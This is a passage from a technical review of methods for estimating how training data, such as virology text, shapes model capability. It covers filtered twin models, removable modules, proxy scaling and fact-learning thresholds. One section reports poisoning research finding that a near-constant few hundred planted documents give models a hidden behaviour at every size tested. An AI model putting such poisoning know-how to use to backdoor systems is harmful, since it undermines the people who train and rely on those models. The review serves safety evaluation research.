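| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's scores are close to filtering's in every column. The adapters scored lower on removed topics, but that model was also worse at general text, so the lower score does not show better removal. But stories are an easy test of whether a method matches filtering, because filtering itself makes little difference to them.

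The second experiment used 800-million-parameter models and real text. The general data were 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The four domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialized code. Each had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The general data included papers in the same format as the domain papers, so that a model could not improve on a domain just by learning how papers are laid out.

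GRAM again came close to the filtered models on general text, retained domains and removed domains. Adapters did about as well. In a few hand-picked sentences, deleting a module raised the loss on technical terms, such as "latency" and "viral" in a sentence about herpes, but hardly at all on ordinary words.

To test whether the knowledge was gone, the team fine-tuned each model on about 0.5 million tokens from each removed domain for up to 200 passes and kept the best result. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while the unlearned model recovered most of what it had lost. This rules out shallow suppression in GRAM, but the sample was only 1.3% of the domain's training text. Roland and colleagues expect a larger sample to restore part of the capability even in filtered models.

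In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) ran a longer test on a forerunner of GRAM. They trained 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia and removed biology. When fine-tuned on biology, the model with deleted parts needed 92 million tokens to match the unfiltered model's loss, compared with 85 and 92 million for two filtered models and 13 million for an unlearned one. By this measure, the model with deleted parts had as much to relearn as a filtered one.

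GRAM produces all five profiles with the compute of one training run, whereas training a filtered model for each profile takes five runs. The team shortened GRAM's training slightly to offset the compute used by its extra neurons, so the comparison behind this fivefold saving is fair. The four modules can be switched on and off in 16 combinations, but the team compared only five of these with filtered models.

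### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

The scaling experiments use seven model sizes, all with compute-optimal training and the same 1% share of domain text. GRAM stayed close to filtering on the removed domains at every size, and both fell further behind the unfiltered model as size increased, as the filtered models did in the protein experiments. However, Roland and colleagues note that, in absolute terms, the larger models still predict the removed domains better than the smaller ones do.

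The ladder tests only one profile, which keeps virology and removes the other three domains (cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp). The team's blog post describes virology as the removed domain, but the paper's only filtered model at each size was trained on virology. An evaluator who wants to know how a large model would behave without virology therefore has to infer it from the results for the other three domains.

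Resistance to fine-tuning also improved with model size, but the test became easier to pass because the fine-tuning sample stayed at about 0.5 million tokens while the training data grew. The sample equalled about 22% of a domain's text for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest.

At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did better on virology than expected from the trend. The team attributes this to gradient accumulation, in which the computer adds up the updates from several small batches before applying them. Below 5 billion parameters, all the small batches in a group came from the same kind of text, and the team compensated by showing GRAM more domain text. At 5 billion, they mixed different kinds of text within each group but kept the extra domain text.

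A check at 200 million parameters supports this account. Mixing the batches raised GRAM's ratio on retained domains from 0.75 to 1.11 but barely changed its ratio on removed domains, which went from 0.70 to 0.69. The anomaly therefore probably does not affect the result on removal. Batch mixing also matters for any twin experiment. A model trained on all the data, but with unmixed batches, scored only 0.76 on the domains, and an evaluator who compared it with the standard model could have mistaken the low score for the effect of missing data.

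The experiments used single runs at the two largest model sizes, so they did not measure how much results vary between seeds at those sizes. They also measured only how well the models predicted text. They did not test whether a model could answer questions or complete a task, or whether the separation would survive the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model.

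### When the filter misses half the documents

All these results assume a correct label on every document. Roland and colleagues also trained 400-million-parameter models after discarding half the labels. The filter treated unlabelled documents as general text, so about half of each domain's text stayed in the corpus. GRAM ran and trained all its modules on unlabelled batches.

With every module deleted, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the removed domains, compared with 0.85 for the filtered model. Adapters also scored 0.85, because their base model had trained on the same unlabelled documents. GRAM was slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99, but that difference is too small to explain the gap on the removed domains. If the absorption account is right, the modules specialized on the labelled documents and then absorbed most of what the model learned from the unlabelled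 ones.

The 0.85 corresponds to a compute slowdown of only about 1.2. An evaluator who saw that result in a filtered twin might conclude that the domain's text contributes little, even though the filter had left half of it in place. Missed documents always make removal look less important than it is, so an evaluator needs to estimate how many relevant documents the filter missed before trusting a small difference between twins.

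Half is an extreme case, since O'Brien and colleagues' list of terms caught 98% of the relevant documents in their test set. But smaller leaks can matter too. When Shilov and colleagues tried to filter Spanish out of a bilingual set of children's stories, the model's loss on Spanish fell quickly if even a few Spanish stories got through. The removable parts they used made the model less sensitive to such errors.

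GRAM's advantage may be smaller with a real filter. In this experiment, labels were missing regardless of a document's content, whereas real filters tend to miss documents that look unusual, such as a news story that mentions a laboratory result. A module that has specialized in research papers may not absorb those. Roland and colleagues leave such errors to future work. They also had to change the sizes of the core and the modules to get good results with half the labels missing, so the 0.60 comes from a different design than the main experiments.

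### Leaving out a whole expert

In an older design, each domain has its own full-sized feedforward network, called an expert. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained models with eight experts, for domains such as medical papers and court opinions. They compared leaving out an expert with retraining the model without that domain's data. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses among, so higher values mean worse predictions.

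| Domain | With expert | Expert left out | Retrained without domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Newswire sentences | 13.7 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| News articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

The averages are fairly close, but on medical papers, leaving out the expert produced only about two thirds of the increase that retraining did. The rest of the benefit of training on those papers presumably stayed in the attention layers and embeddings, which had trained on every domain. In two of the eight domains, including news articles, the model without the expert did worse than the retrained one. Gururangan and colleagues state that removing an expert does not guarantee that the model forgets the domain.

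DEMix also needs plenty of text for every domain. On the children's stories, Roland and colleagues found that DEMix's compute ratio was only 0.25 on general text and 0.18 on retained topics. Each DEMix expert must learn basic English from its own share of the data, whereas GRAM's modules can rely on the core.

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of public text. They then froze its weights and trained a separate expert on each of seven other datasets, such as news or mathematics. Because no other expert learned from the news data, leaving out the news expert is guaranteed to remove that data's influence completely in the basic version. An optional last step adjusts the weights that choose between experts, using public documents selected for their similarity to each dataset, and could leave a faint trace of the removed data.

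As with sharded fine-tuning, the guarantee covers only the added data. When Shi and colleagues left out the news expert, the system became worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks. But this test could show only a small effect, because the public model, which had not trained on the news set, already scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full system.

### Using the reduced model as a control

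With accurate labels, the simplest control in these experiments is the filtered model under the adapters. Its weights never trained on the sensitive domains, so removing the adapters removes the influence of that data exactly. At 800 million parameters, the adapters also matched GRAM. FlexOlmo applies the same principle at 7 billion parameters. This approach requires training on the sensitive data in a separate phase at the end, which may teach the model something different from mixing the data in throughout. GRAM mixes it in, as ordinary training does, but its removal is not exact. Its clearest advantage is with incomplete labels.

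GRAM saves compute only if the developer builds the target model this way or needs controls for several subjects. If the target is an ordinary model that already exists, one GRAM run takes as much compute as one filtered twin, gives a less certain result, and produces a model with a different structure from the target's.

Deleting a module may leave some domain knowledge in the shared weights, or the shared weights may work badly because they had come to depend on the module. When the team ran a module on every batch of general text, deleting the modules cut the compute ratio on general text to 0.79. A test on general text can detect that damage, but remaining knowledge is harder to detect because a few memorized facts would barely change the average loss on a domain.

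The evidence that little knowledge remains comes from comparisons with models trained on filtered data, which researchers have made only at sizes where they could afford to train both models. Shilov and colleagues found that less knowledge leaked into the shared weights as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. That trend is encouraging, but those models are tiny. Making the same comparison for a frontier model would require the filtered training run that GRAM is meant to replace.

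To check for leaks without training a second model for comparison, a developer could add documents about invented facts to the virology data before training. No other text could teach those facts, so the developer would already know how a model trained without them would score. If the model could still answer questions about them after the module was deleted, or relearned them unusually fast, the shared weights must have kept something. A pass would be weaker evidence than a failure, because real virology overlaps with the general text far more than invented facts do.

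## Whether small models rank training sets as large ones do

The largest twins of known size have 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. Applying their results to larger models requires assuming that a change in the training data affects small and large models similarly. AI developers make the same assumption when they use small models to choose between training sets, and several groups have tested it by training both small and large models.

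### Ten training sets at several model sizes

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models on ten different training sets. Six were samples of existing text, such as Wikipedia, books or scientific papers. Algorithms selected the other four, including one of text expected to make a model worse. On each set, they trained a reference model with 760 million parameters and several smaller proxies, all with compute-optimal training. They measured every model's loss on six test sets and calculated how closely the proxies' losses tracked the reference models'.

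The agreement was generally close. Losses from proxies with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less compute, correlated highly with the reference models' losses. The proxies' exact size and compute are uncertain, because the paper's appendix lists the small models in the same graph as having 82 million parameters and using 85 times less compute. With the smallest proxies, at about 40 million parameters and 370 times less compute, the correlation stayed high on four test sets but weakened on the question-and-answer sets SQuAD and TriviaQA.

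Ten points are few for a correlation, and these training sets differ greatly. A model trained only on Markdown files will predict ordinary web text badly at any size, and one or two such extremes can raise the correlation considerably. The training sets of an evaluator's twins are much more alike. Even O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed less than a tenth of the documents.

An experiment with image classifiers in the same paper comes closer to removing chosen data. Khaddaj and colleagues deleted up to 10% of the training images, sometimes choosing from the images with the most influence on a particular test image. They measured how strongly classifiers with 0.7 million and 45 million parameters preferred the right label for that test image. The effects at the two sizes were proportional to each other, but the experiment covered only four test images.

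### What a high correlation allows

Suppose that the losses of small and large models on a test set follow a straight line across training sets:

L_large = a + b × L_small.

The correlation is exactly 1 for any a and any positive b. An evaluator who knows only that the correlation is high can predict which of two training sets will give the large model the lower loss, but not how much lower, because the difference depends on b. The large model's actual loss depends on both a and b. Estimating them takes at least two large training runs, which the small models were supposed to replace.

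The effect of changing the training set can vary greatly with model size. In Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, filtering raised the loss on viral proteins at every size, but by almost 30 times as much in the largest pair of models as in the smallest.

The figures in the next table are invented. A small and a large model train on four versions of a corpus, and their losses on virology questions fit L_large = 2 × L_small − 4.8 exactly. Assume that a model can answer the questions if its loss is below 2.5.

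| Virology text left in (invented figures) | Small model's loss | Large model's loss | Small model can answer | Large model can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 2.8 | No | No |
| A tenth | 3.6 | 2.4 | No | Yes |
| Half | 3.5 | 2.2 | No | Yes |
| All | 3.4 | 2.0 | No | Yes |

The small model's losses rank the four versions of the training set correctly. But the small model can't answer the questions whichever version it trains on, so its answers make a filter that misses a tenth of the virology text look as good as one that misses none. The large model can learn to answer the questions from that tenth.

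Khaddaj and colleagues found a real case of the same kind on HellaSwag and on COPA, a test of cause and effect. The small proxies were no more accurate than random guessing, but their losses still correlated highly with those of the reference models, which scored well above chance after training on the same data.

This is possible because loss changes whenever the probability of the right answer changes, while accuracy changes only when the right answer becomes more probable than the wrong ones. If the right answer rises from 5% to 15% while a wrong one stays at 40%, the loss on the right answer falls by 1.1 nats and the accuracy doesn't change. A developer choosing training data can therefore learn from the loss of models that fail the test. But the failure doesn't show an evaluator that the knowledge is absent.

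### Whether factual recall is harder to predict

The SQuAD and TriviaQA results are weak evidence that small models are poor guides to factual recall in particular. Each SQuAD question comes with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer, so SQuAD mainly tests reading. A small model may do badly because it can't yet use the passage well, which has little to do with the facts stored in its weights.

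TriviaQA depends more on recall if the model gets no supporting text. But its creators also presented it as a reading test, and Khaddaj and colleagues omit it from their descriptions of their test sets, so it is unclear how much their models had to rely on recall.

A larger study suggests otherwise. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 training sets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and with three seeds each. For every pair of training sets, they checked whether the set that produced better small models also produced better 1-billion-parameter models, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. With 150-million-parameter models, which take about a fortieth of the compute, the rankings agreed for about 80% of pairs.

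That leaves about 60 of the 300 pairs wrong. Some must have been near-ties, since the standard deviation in accuracy between seeds at 1 billion parameters was up to 2 points for some training sets. But Magnusson and colleagues also found that performance trends for different training sets often crossed as models grew. A ranking at one small size can't predict those reversals. Fitting curves to several sizes could in principle, but none of the eight methods they tried did better than the simple ranking for the same compute.

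MMLU tests factual knowledge, yet it was among the easiest benchmarks to predict and needed much less compute than HellaSwag. Factual content alone therefore doesn't explain which benchmarks are hard to predict. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were better than guessing only when they came from partly trained models of the full target size.

On the easier tests, the total probability that a model gave to all the answer options, right and wrong, ranked the training sets at least as well as any other measure at most small sizes. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total may reflect exposure to the subject, because a model familiar with a subject gives higher probability even to wrong answers that sound relevant. A small model's results can then indicate that a corpus will help a larger model with biology before the small model knows the answers itself, which is a reason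 for caution when using small models to study absent knowledge.

### Comparisons that change with the learning rate

Magnusson and colleagues used one set of training settings for all 25 training sets at each model size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this common practice makes the comparison fragile. Before a full run, a developer tunes the settings to the chosen data, so it is more useful to compare training sets when each has its own best settings.

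A small change in learning rate can reverse how small models rank two training sets. In one experiment, some GPT-2 models with 125 million parameters trained on DCLM, a widely used set of filtered web text, and others trained on a version from which a stricter filter had removed more repetitive documents. At one ordinary learning rate, the models trained on DCLM had lower loss and better benchmark scores. At a slightly higher rate, the models trained on the stricter version did better on both.

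Their explanation starts from a single training step. With learning rate η, the step changes the test loss by about

−ηa + (η²/2)b.

Here a measures how closely the direction of the update matches the direction that would reduce the test loss, and b measures how sharply the test loss curves along the update. If a₁ is larger than a₂, training set 1 does better at very low learning rates. But if b₁ is also larger than b₂, set 2 does better once η exceeds 2(a₁ − a₂)/(b₁ − b₂).

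Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training proxies at a very low learning rate, around 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ instead of the usual 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, so that the first term dominates. They tested this on 23 training sets, with proxies of 70 to 125 million parameters and target models of 774 million and 1 billion. They tuned the target models separately for each training set.

At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between the proxies and the 774-million-parameter target was below 0.75. At low rates, it rose above 0.92 for all three kinds of proxy. The difference was larger on individual subjects and benchmarks, where standard rates often gave near-zero or negative correlations. With low rates, the rankings also held up well under different batch sizes and up to eight times as much training per parameter.

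Six of the 23 training sets are versions of the Pile, a large mixture of text from many sources, that each leave out one source, such as Wikipedia or the medical papers of PubMed Central. Each resembles the filtered half of a twin pair, but the 23 sets didn't include the complete Pile, so none of the six could be compared with its unfiltered twin. A high correlation across 23 varied sets doesn't establish that leaving out one source had the same effect at both model sizes.

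The remedy ranks corpora well but is a poor way to build a control. A model trained at such a low learning rate learns too slowly for ordinary use, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so neither twin would learn much about the forget domain. The low rate preserves the quantity a, which mainly reflects how similar the training text is to the test text. A corpus can closely resemble virology questions without teaching the proxy to answer any of them.

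Their criticism still matters for twin experiments. A researcher could train both twins at several ordinary learning rates and check whether the gap on the forget domain persists. A large gap probably would persist, since the missing text is directly relevant to the test, but a small difference on the retain domain could easily change sign.

### Rankings that reverse with size

Careful tuning can't make a small model rank training sets as a larger one would if the best data really do differ between the two sizes. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports such a reversal between models of fairly similar size. On text derived from Wikipedia, a model with 35 million parameters had a lower loss when the target data were repeated 36 times than when they were repeated 24 times. At 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions gave the lower loss, by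 0.139 nats.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found a reversal in quality filtering, the standard practice of discarding repetitive, garbled or otherwise poor web text. They took 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text and applied five common filters, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, often for many passes, and measured loss on three other text collections.

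The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute and the best with enough compute. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version, but only after long training. At 15 million parameters, models trained on the unfiltered text showed no sign of overtaking those trained on four of the five filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens. Someone who had only the smallest models would have recommended filtering, which would have been wrong for the larger models with enough training.

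The reversal comes later when there is more text. For a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook one of the filtered versions after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three passes over 2 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion. For a web collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project a reversal at about 10³⁰ operations, or 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ that they cite for frontier pretraining. Two ways of fitting the trend give that figure, but both extrapolate to a collection 24,000 times larger than the largest one tested.

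### Why removing a subject is different

These results do not mean that the effect of removing a subject also fades in large models. A quality filter mostly removes text that helps little on the test. A small model with limited training does better when all its text is useful, while a large model can also absorb the poor text and gain something from it, so the filter's initial advantage shrinks and eventually becomes a disadvantage.

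Removing virology text removes what helps most on a virology test, so the filtered model has no initial advantage to lose. In the protein and GRAM experiments, the disadvantage of filtering grew with model size. Both patterns are consistent with larger models learning more from whatever the filter removed.

A simplified model in Mohri and colleagues' paper makes the difference concrete. It treats a trained model's answer as a weighted vote among similar training examples. Suppose that examples with the right answer hold a share p of the vote, and that a filter keeps a fraction t of those examples and a fraction f of the others. The right answer's new share is

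pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

If 90% of the relevant examples are right (p = 0.9), a quality filter that keeps 30% of the right examples and 10% of the others raises that share only to 0.96, because it was already high. A subject filter might keep 1% of the right examples and 90% of the others, which mostly concern something else, and so lower the share to 0.09.

Another of their experiments adds to the concern that larger models learn more from whatever a filter misses. They shuffled the words within extra web pages and added these pages to the 670-million-token sample. This raised the loss of the 15-million-parameter models, but after about 11 billion tokens of training, the 330-million-parameter models had a lower loss than with the original sample alone, except with the largest addition of shuffled text. Mohri and colleagues note that a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts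 "France" and "Paris" close together. Stray mentions of a filtered subject could help a large model in the same way.

### The distance to a frontier model

A change in training data often has a similar relative effect on the losses of small and large models whose compute differs by up to a few hundredfold. Small models can therefore help a developer choose between two filters before an expensive run. But the developer can't infer from their losses that the large model will lack a capability, because capability depends on the large model's actual level of performance and can change abruptly if it learns facts that smaller models don't.

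The gap to a frontier model is also far wider than any these studies tested. Khaddaj and colleagues' reference models each took about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, and the frontier figure that Mohri and colleagues cite is about 7 million times higher. Reaching it would take three more steps of 175-fold each. An evaluator would have to assume that the ranking holds across all three, which is risky given the observed reversals.

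## Facts that models learn only above a certain size

Comparing two small twin models, one trained on the target facts and one not, can mislead because both may be too small to learn those facts. The twin trained on them then scores no better than the other. Gu, Lyu and colleagues showed in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) that a small model can fail to learn facts even after training on each one hundreds of times.

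### Biographies mixed into web text

Gu and colleagues invented people and gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. They wrote these details into short biographies, varying the wording and sentence order each time a biography appeared in training. They then mixed the biographies into educational web pages at a fixed share of the tokens. Because the details are random, a model could not learn them from any other text. They tested each model by giving it the start of a sentence about a person and accepting only an exact match. Choosing at random among valid answers would score 0.44%.

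The first experiment used 320,000 biographies and models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained on 32 billion tokens. At every share from 10% to 40%, accuracy stayed near zero until the models reached a certain size, then rose quickly to above 60%. This happened at a smaller model size when the share was larger.

Accuracy also jumped when the team kept the model's size fixed and raised the share. The table gives averages over three seeds for a model with 70 million parameters.

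| Biographies' share of training tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 10%, 15% and 20% | 0.4 |
| 25% | 0.8 |
| 30% | 7.3 |
| 35% | 27.5 |
| 40% | 40.4 |
| 45% | 58.1 |

Random variation between seeds doesn't explain the threshold, since the standard deviation was at most 3.1 points. A 410-million-parameter model trained on four times as many biographies learned almost none of them at shares up to 30%, but scored 80% at a share of 40%.

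Longer training barely helped at low shares. At a share of 20%, the 70-million-parameter model's accuracy was still near zero after 16 times as much training, or about 3,000 passes over each biography. The larger model did no better after four times as much training, or about 200 passes over each biography. As the share fell from 80%, the training that the small model needed to reach a given accuracy at first rose in proportion to 1/share, but below 40% it rose much faster. At 25%, the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as predicted by a power law fitted to the higher shares.

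The biographies fill a fifth of the corpus here, a larger share than any ordinary subject has in a web corpus. But they cover 320,000 people, so any one biography comes up only about once in 160 million tokens.

The jump also appeared in the loss on the biographies, so loss would not have given much warning of it, although loss can show progress that accuracy doesn't, as it did for the small models that failed HellaSwag. Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds for calculating the slope of a line, so the effect isn't confined to facts.

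### How a model divides a limited capacity

Gu and colleagues explain the jump by treating a fully trained model as if it had a fixed capacity of M bits and used each bit where it lowered the average loss most. Let r be the biographies' share of the training data and p the probability that a given fact comes up in the biography text. Storing such a fact lowers the average loss by r × p per bit.

A bit used on web text becomes less valuable as the model grows, because the model learns the most useful patterns first. If the loss on web text falls with capacity as A/M^α, plus a constant, one more bit lowers the overall loss by (1 − r) × Aα/M^(α+1). The facts become worth storing when the two values are equal:

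r / (1 − r) = Aα / (p × M^(α+1)).

Using every bit of capacity for web text is best until the model reaches this point, after which storing facts is the better use. Because all the facts appear equally often, they become worth storing at about the same model size. For small shares, the critical share is therefore proportional to 1/(p × M^(α+1)), and the frequency that a single fact needs in the whole corpus is proportional to 1/M^(α+1).

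Ordinary training doesn't solve this allocation problem exactly, so the formula needs testing. The team trained models on 10,000 biographies that appeared at very different frequencies and recorded the lowest frequency at which accuracy was still at least 80%. This minimum frequency was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. The loss on web text gave α ≈ 0.283, which predicts a power of 1.283. These exponents imply that a model ten times larger can learn facts that are 14 to 19 times rarer.

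The two main experiments allow a numerical check. The 70-million-parameter model began to learn 320,000 biographies when they made up about 30% of the training tokens, or 0.43 biography tokens for each web token. With 1.28 million biographies, each appears a quarter as often, so the same model would need a ratio of 1.7. A 410-million-parameter model is 5.9 times larger, which should lower the required ratio by a factor of 5.9^1.283, or 9.7, to 0.18, a share of 15%. Using the measured exponent of 1.152 instead gives a share of 18%.

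In the experiment, however, the larger model had still learned almost nothing at a share of 30%. The formula correctly predicts that larger models need a smaller share to learn the same facts, but its estimate of the threshold here is about half the real value. Too little training can't fully explain the difference, because the model also failed at 20% after training four times longer. The number of parameters may be only a rough measure of capacity.

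Published models show a similar trend. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects, as measured by visits to the subjects' Wikipedia pages. The trend is loose. When Gu and colleagues used a fit across 30 models to estimate the size of GPT-4, the 95% interval ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters.

### The replication at 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters

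Gu and colleagues also found a threshold in the share of biographies in the training data for Pythia models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. To save compute, they used only 20,000 biographies and 2 billion training tokens for the smaller model, and 10,000 biographies and 1 billion tokens for the larger. The larger model therefore trained on about 0.14 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 in compute-optimal training.

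Runs this short can't test the capacity account. Scaled up from the 70-million-parameter result, the formula gives the 6.9-billion-parameter model a threshold for 10,000 biographies at a share of less than 0.01%. At that share, a billion tokens would hold only a few hundred biographies. The observed threshold presumably arose because each biography appeared too few times in training, while the model still had plenty of spare capacity. The team also varied only the share at these sizes, so the replication does not show that a 6.9-billion-parameter model learns facts that a 2.8-billion-parameter one can't.

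### A false "no effect"

The 410-million-parameter runs show what an evaluator would see in a twin pair below the threshold. The model trained on web text alone scored 0.00%. The models whose training mix included 10% to 30% biographies, drawn from a set of 1.28 million, scored between 0.39% and 0.45%, about the same as choosing at random among valid answers. They had learned that a city follows "was born in", but not which city each person was born in.

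An evaluator would conclude from such a pair that the model learned nothing from the biographies about the people in them. This conclusion is correct for the small model but wrong for a model above the threshold. An evaluator should therefore check that the exposed twin scores well above chance on the target facts before relying on a pair that shows no effect.

In the scale ladders for viral proteins and for GRAM, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models instead widened gradually. The two patterns are compatible. Gu and colleagues point out that a real dataset contains many kinds of knowledge, which differ in difficulty and may need to appear at different frequencies to be learned. If each fact has its own threshold, the average can rise smoothly even though models learn each fact suddenly.

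If the gap between models trained with and without the data grows smoothly with model size, the smallest pair underestimates the effect on a larger model, but the trend across sizes shows that the gap is growing. Extending the trend can still give an estimate that is too high if the gap stops growing, or too low if many of the facts can be learned only by models larger than any tested. When no tested model is large enough to learn any of the target facts, every pair shows a gap of zero, so there is no trend to extend and the estimate always understates the importance of the data.

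The formula also suggests how large a model must be to learn facts from the mentions a filter misses. A filter that misses 1% of the mentions makes each fact 100 times rarer. If the powers of 1.152 and 1.283 hold over a wide enough range, a model must then be 36 to 54 times larger than the smallest model that could learn the facts from the full corpus.

### Keeping the share or the number of documents

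A proxy model trains on a smaller corpus than the target model, so the researcher has to decide how much of the data under study to include. Suppose the target model has 500 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, including 5,000 documents that state a certain fact. The proxy has 1 billion parameters and trains on 20 billion tokens. Including the documents in the same proportion leaves 10 of them in the proxy's corpus, while including all 5,000 makes the fact 500 times more frequent than in the target model's corpus.

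The strongest evidence for keeping the number of documents fixed, rather than their share of the training data, comes from work on data poisoning, in which someone plants documents in a training set to give the model a hidden behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with three seeds per setting. The same few hundred documents were enough to produce the behaviour at every size, although their share of the compute-optimal corpus fell more than twentyfold. For the two smallest models, halving or doubling the amount of ordinary text made little difference.

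*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) points the other way. The team trained pairs of models at two sizes, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The largest are slightly bigger than O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, but each pair differs in text that the team added to one model's training data, such as biographies, book passages and test questions, in up to 256 copies. With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less of this text on nearly all the tests when the corpus was larger, so the text's share of the corpus mattered at a fixed model size.

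The results may differ partly because the poisoned documents all taught one simple behaviour, which probably takes little capacity, whereas each biography contained separate details. Souly and colleagues tested only a few behaviours and leave open whether more complex ones need more documents. The number of documents needed to plant a behaviour is therefore a poor guide to the number a model needs to learn virology.

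In *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues found that the larger model memorized text from fewer copies. In the poisoning experiments, the model usually grew along with the corpus, so its greater ability to learn from rare documents could also have offset the dilution of the poisoned documents.

Gu and colleagues' formula gives a similar result when the model and corpus grow together. A compute-optimal corpus grows in proportion to M, while the required frequency falls in proportion to M^-1.152 or M^-1.283. The required number of mentions therefore falls slowly. Across the range of model sizes in the poisoning experiments, it falls to between 42% and 63% of its value at the smallest size. Souly and colleagues tried only three document counts, so they could easily have missed a change of that size. The comparison is rough, because the formula assumes much longer training than compute-optimal runs provide.

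For an isolated fact, it is therefore better to keep the number of documents than their share of the training data. In the example, the formula would require the fact to be 1,300 to 2,900 times more frequent in the proxy's training data than in the target's. Keeping all 5,000 documents makes it only 500 times more frequent, so the proxy is still at a disadvantage. Keeping the share would put it at a far greater disadvantage, because the fact would be no more frequent than in the target's data.

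A whole subject is harder to scale down. If virology fills 1% of the 10-trillion-token corpus, it takes up 100 billion tokens, which cannot fit in a corpus of 20 billion. The researcher could instead include fewer distinct facts and repeat each one more often. Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model with biographies fixed at 20% of the data. The model scored 0.4% when trained on all 1.28 million biographies, 39.8% when trained on a random 720,000, and 1.2% when trained on 800,000. A researcher who tried only one subset could easily choose one slightly too large for the model to learn.

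Changing the frequency also makes the proxy less like the target. Souly and colleagues found that when a batch contained many planted documents, the model needed more of them in total, so researchers who pack many into the proxy's corpus may underestimate what each document teaches. In *Hubble*, 1-billion-parameter models forgot text that appeared only in the first quarter of training and memorized more when it all appeared in the last quarter, so the proxy's documents should be spread through training in the same way as the target's.

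Trying both choices takes only one extra run, because both comparisons can use the same model trained without the data. If the data have an effect only when the researcher keeps the original number of examples, the zero result in the other comparison was probably a threshold effect.

### Predicting when an ability will appear

Ideally, a researcher could tell from the small models how close they were to a threshold. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to do this for whole tasks in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. Models fine-tuned on a task began to beat chance at a lower level of capability than models given a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning data lowered that level further. The team fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back to the amount of data in an ordinary prompt to predict the pretraining loss at which a model should start to succeed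 without fine-tuning.

The curve, fitted to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, predicted the loss of 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models to within 0.1 nats on all four tasks. It could predict the loss at up to about four times the compute of the models used for the fit on MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, but only about twice on tests of common sense and grammar. In compute-optimal training, four times the compute gives a model with only twice the parameters.

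The method also correctly predicted which of two training sets would let models improve on MMLU at a higher loss, and therefore earlier. A twin experiment needs a similar prediction, but these two sets differed much more than twins' training sets do. The method would be harder to use for absent facts, because fine-tuning on the facts teaches them to both twins. Fine-tuning on only some of Gu and colleagues' biographies would reveal nothing about the random details in the others.

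*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on how task performance changes with pretraining loss. After transformation, the data closely fit a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

Some abilities also depend on the random seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained to add numbers fell into two groups at many sizes, one that could add longer numbers than those in training and one that did badly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar variation in Pythia models trained with ten seeds at each size. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million succeeded on a test of repeating a sequence from the prompt, but some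 smaller models never did.

The ability appeared abruptly, when several attention heads (the parts of the network that bring in information from earlier tokens) learned the patterns required for the task. Copying those patterns into an earlier checkpoint reproduced most of the improvement.

For twins, this creates the opposite error to the one from the biographies. If the exposed twin acquires an ability by chance and the filtered twin doesn't, that pair shows a large effect unrelated to the missing data. Near such a threshold, a researcher should compare how many seeds succeed with and without the data, because an average over successful and failed seeds may not match any actual model.

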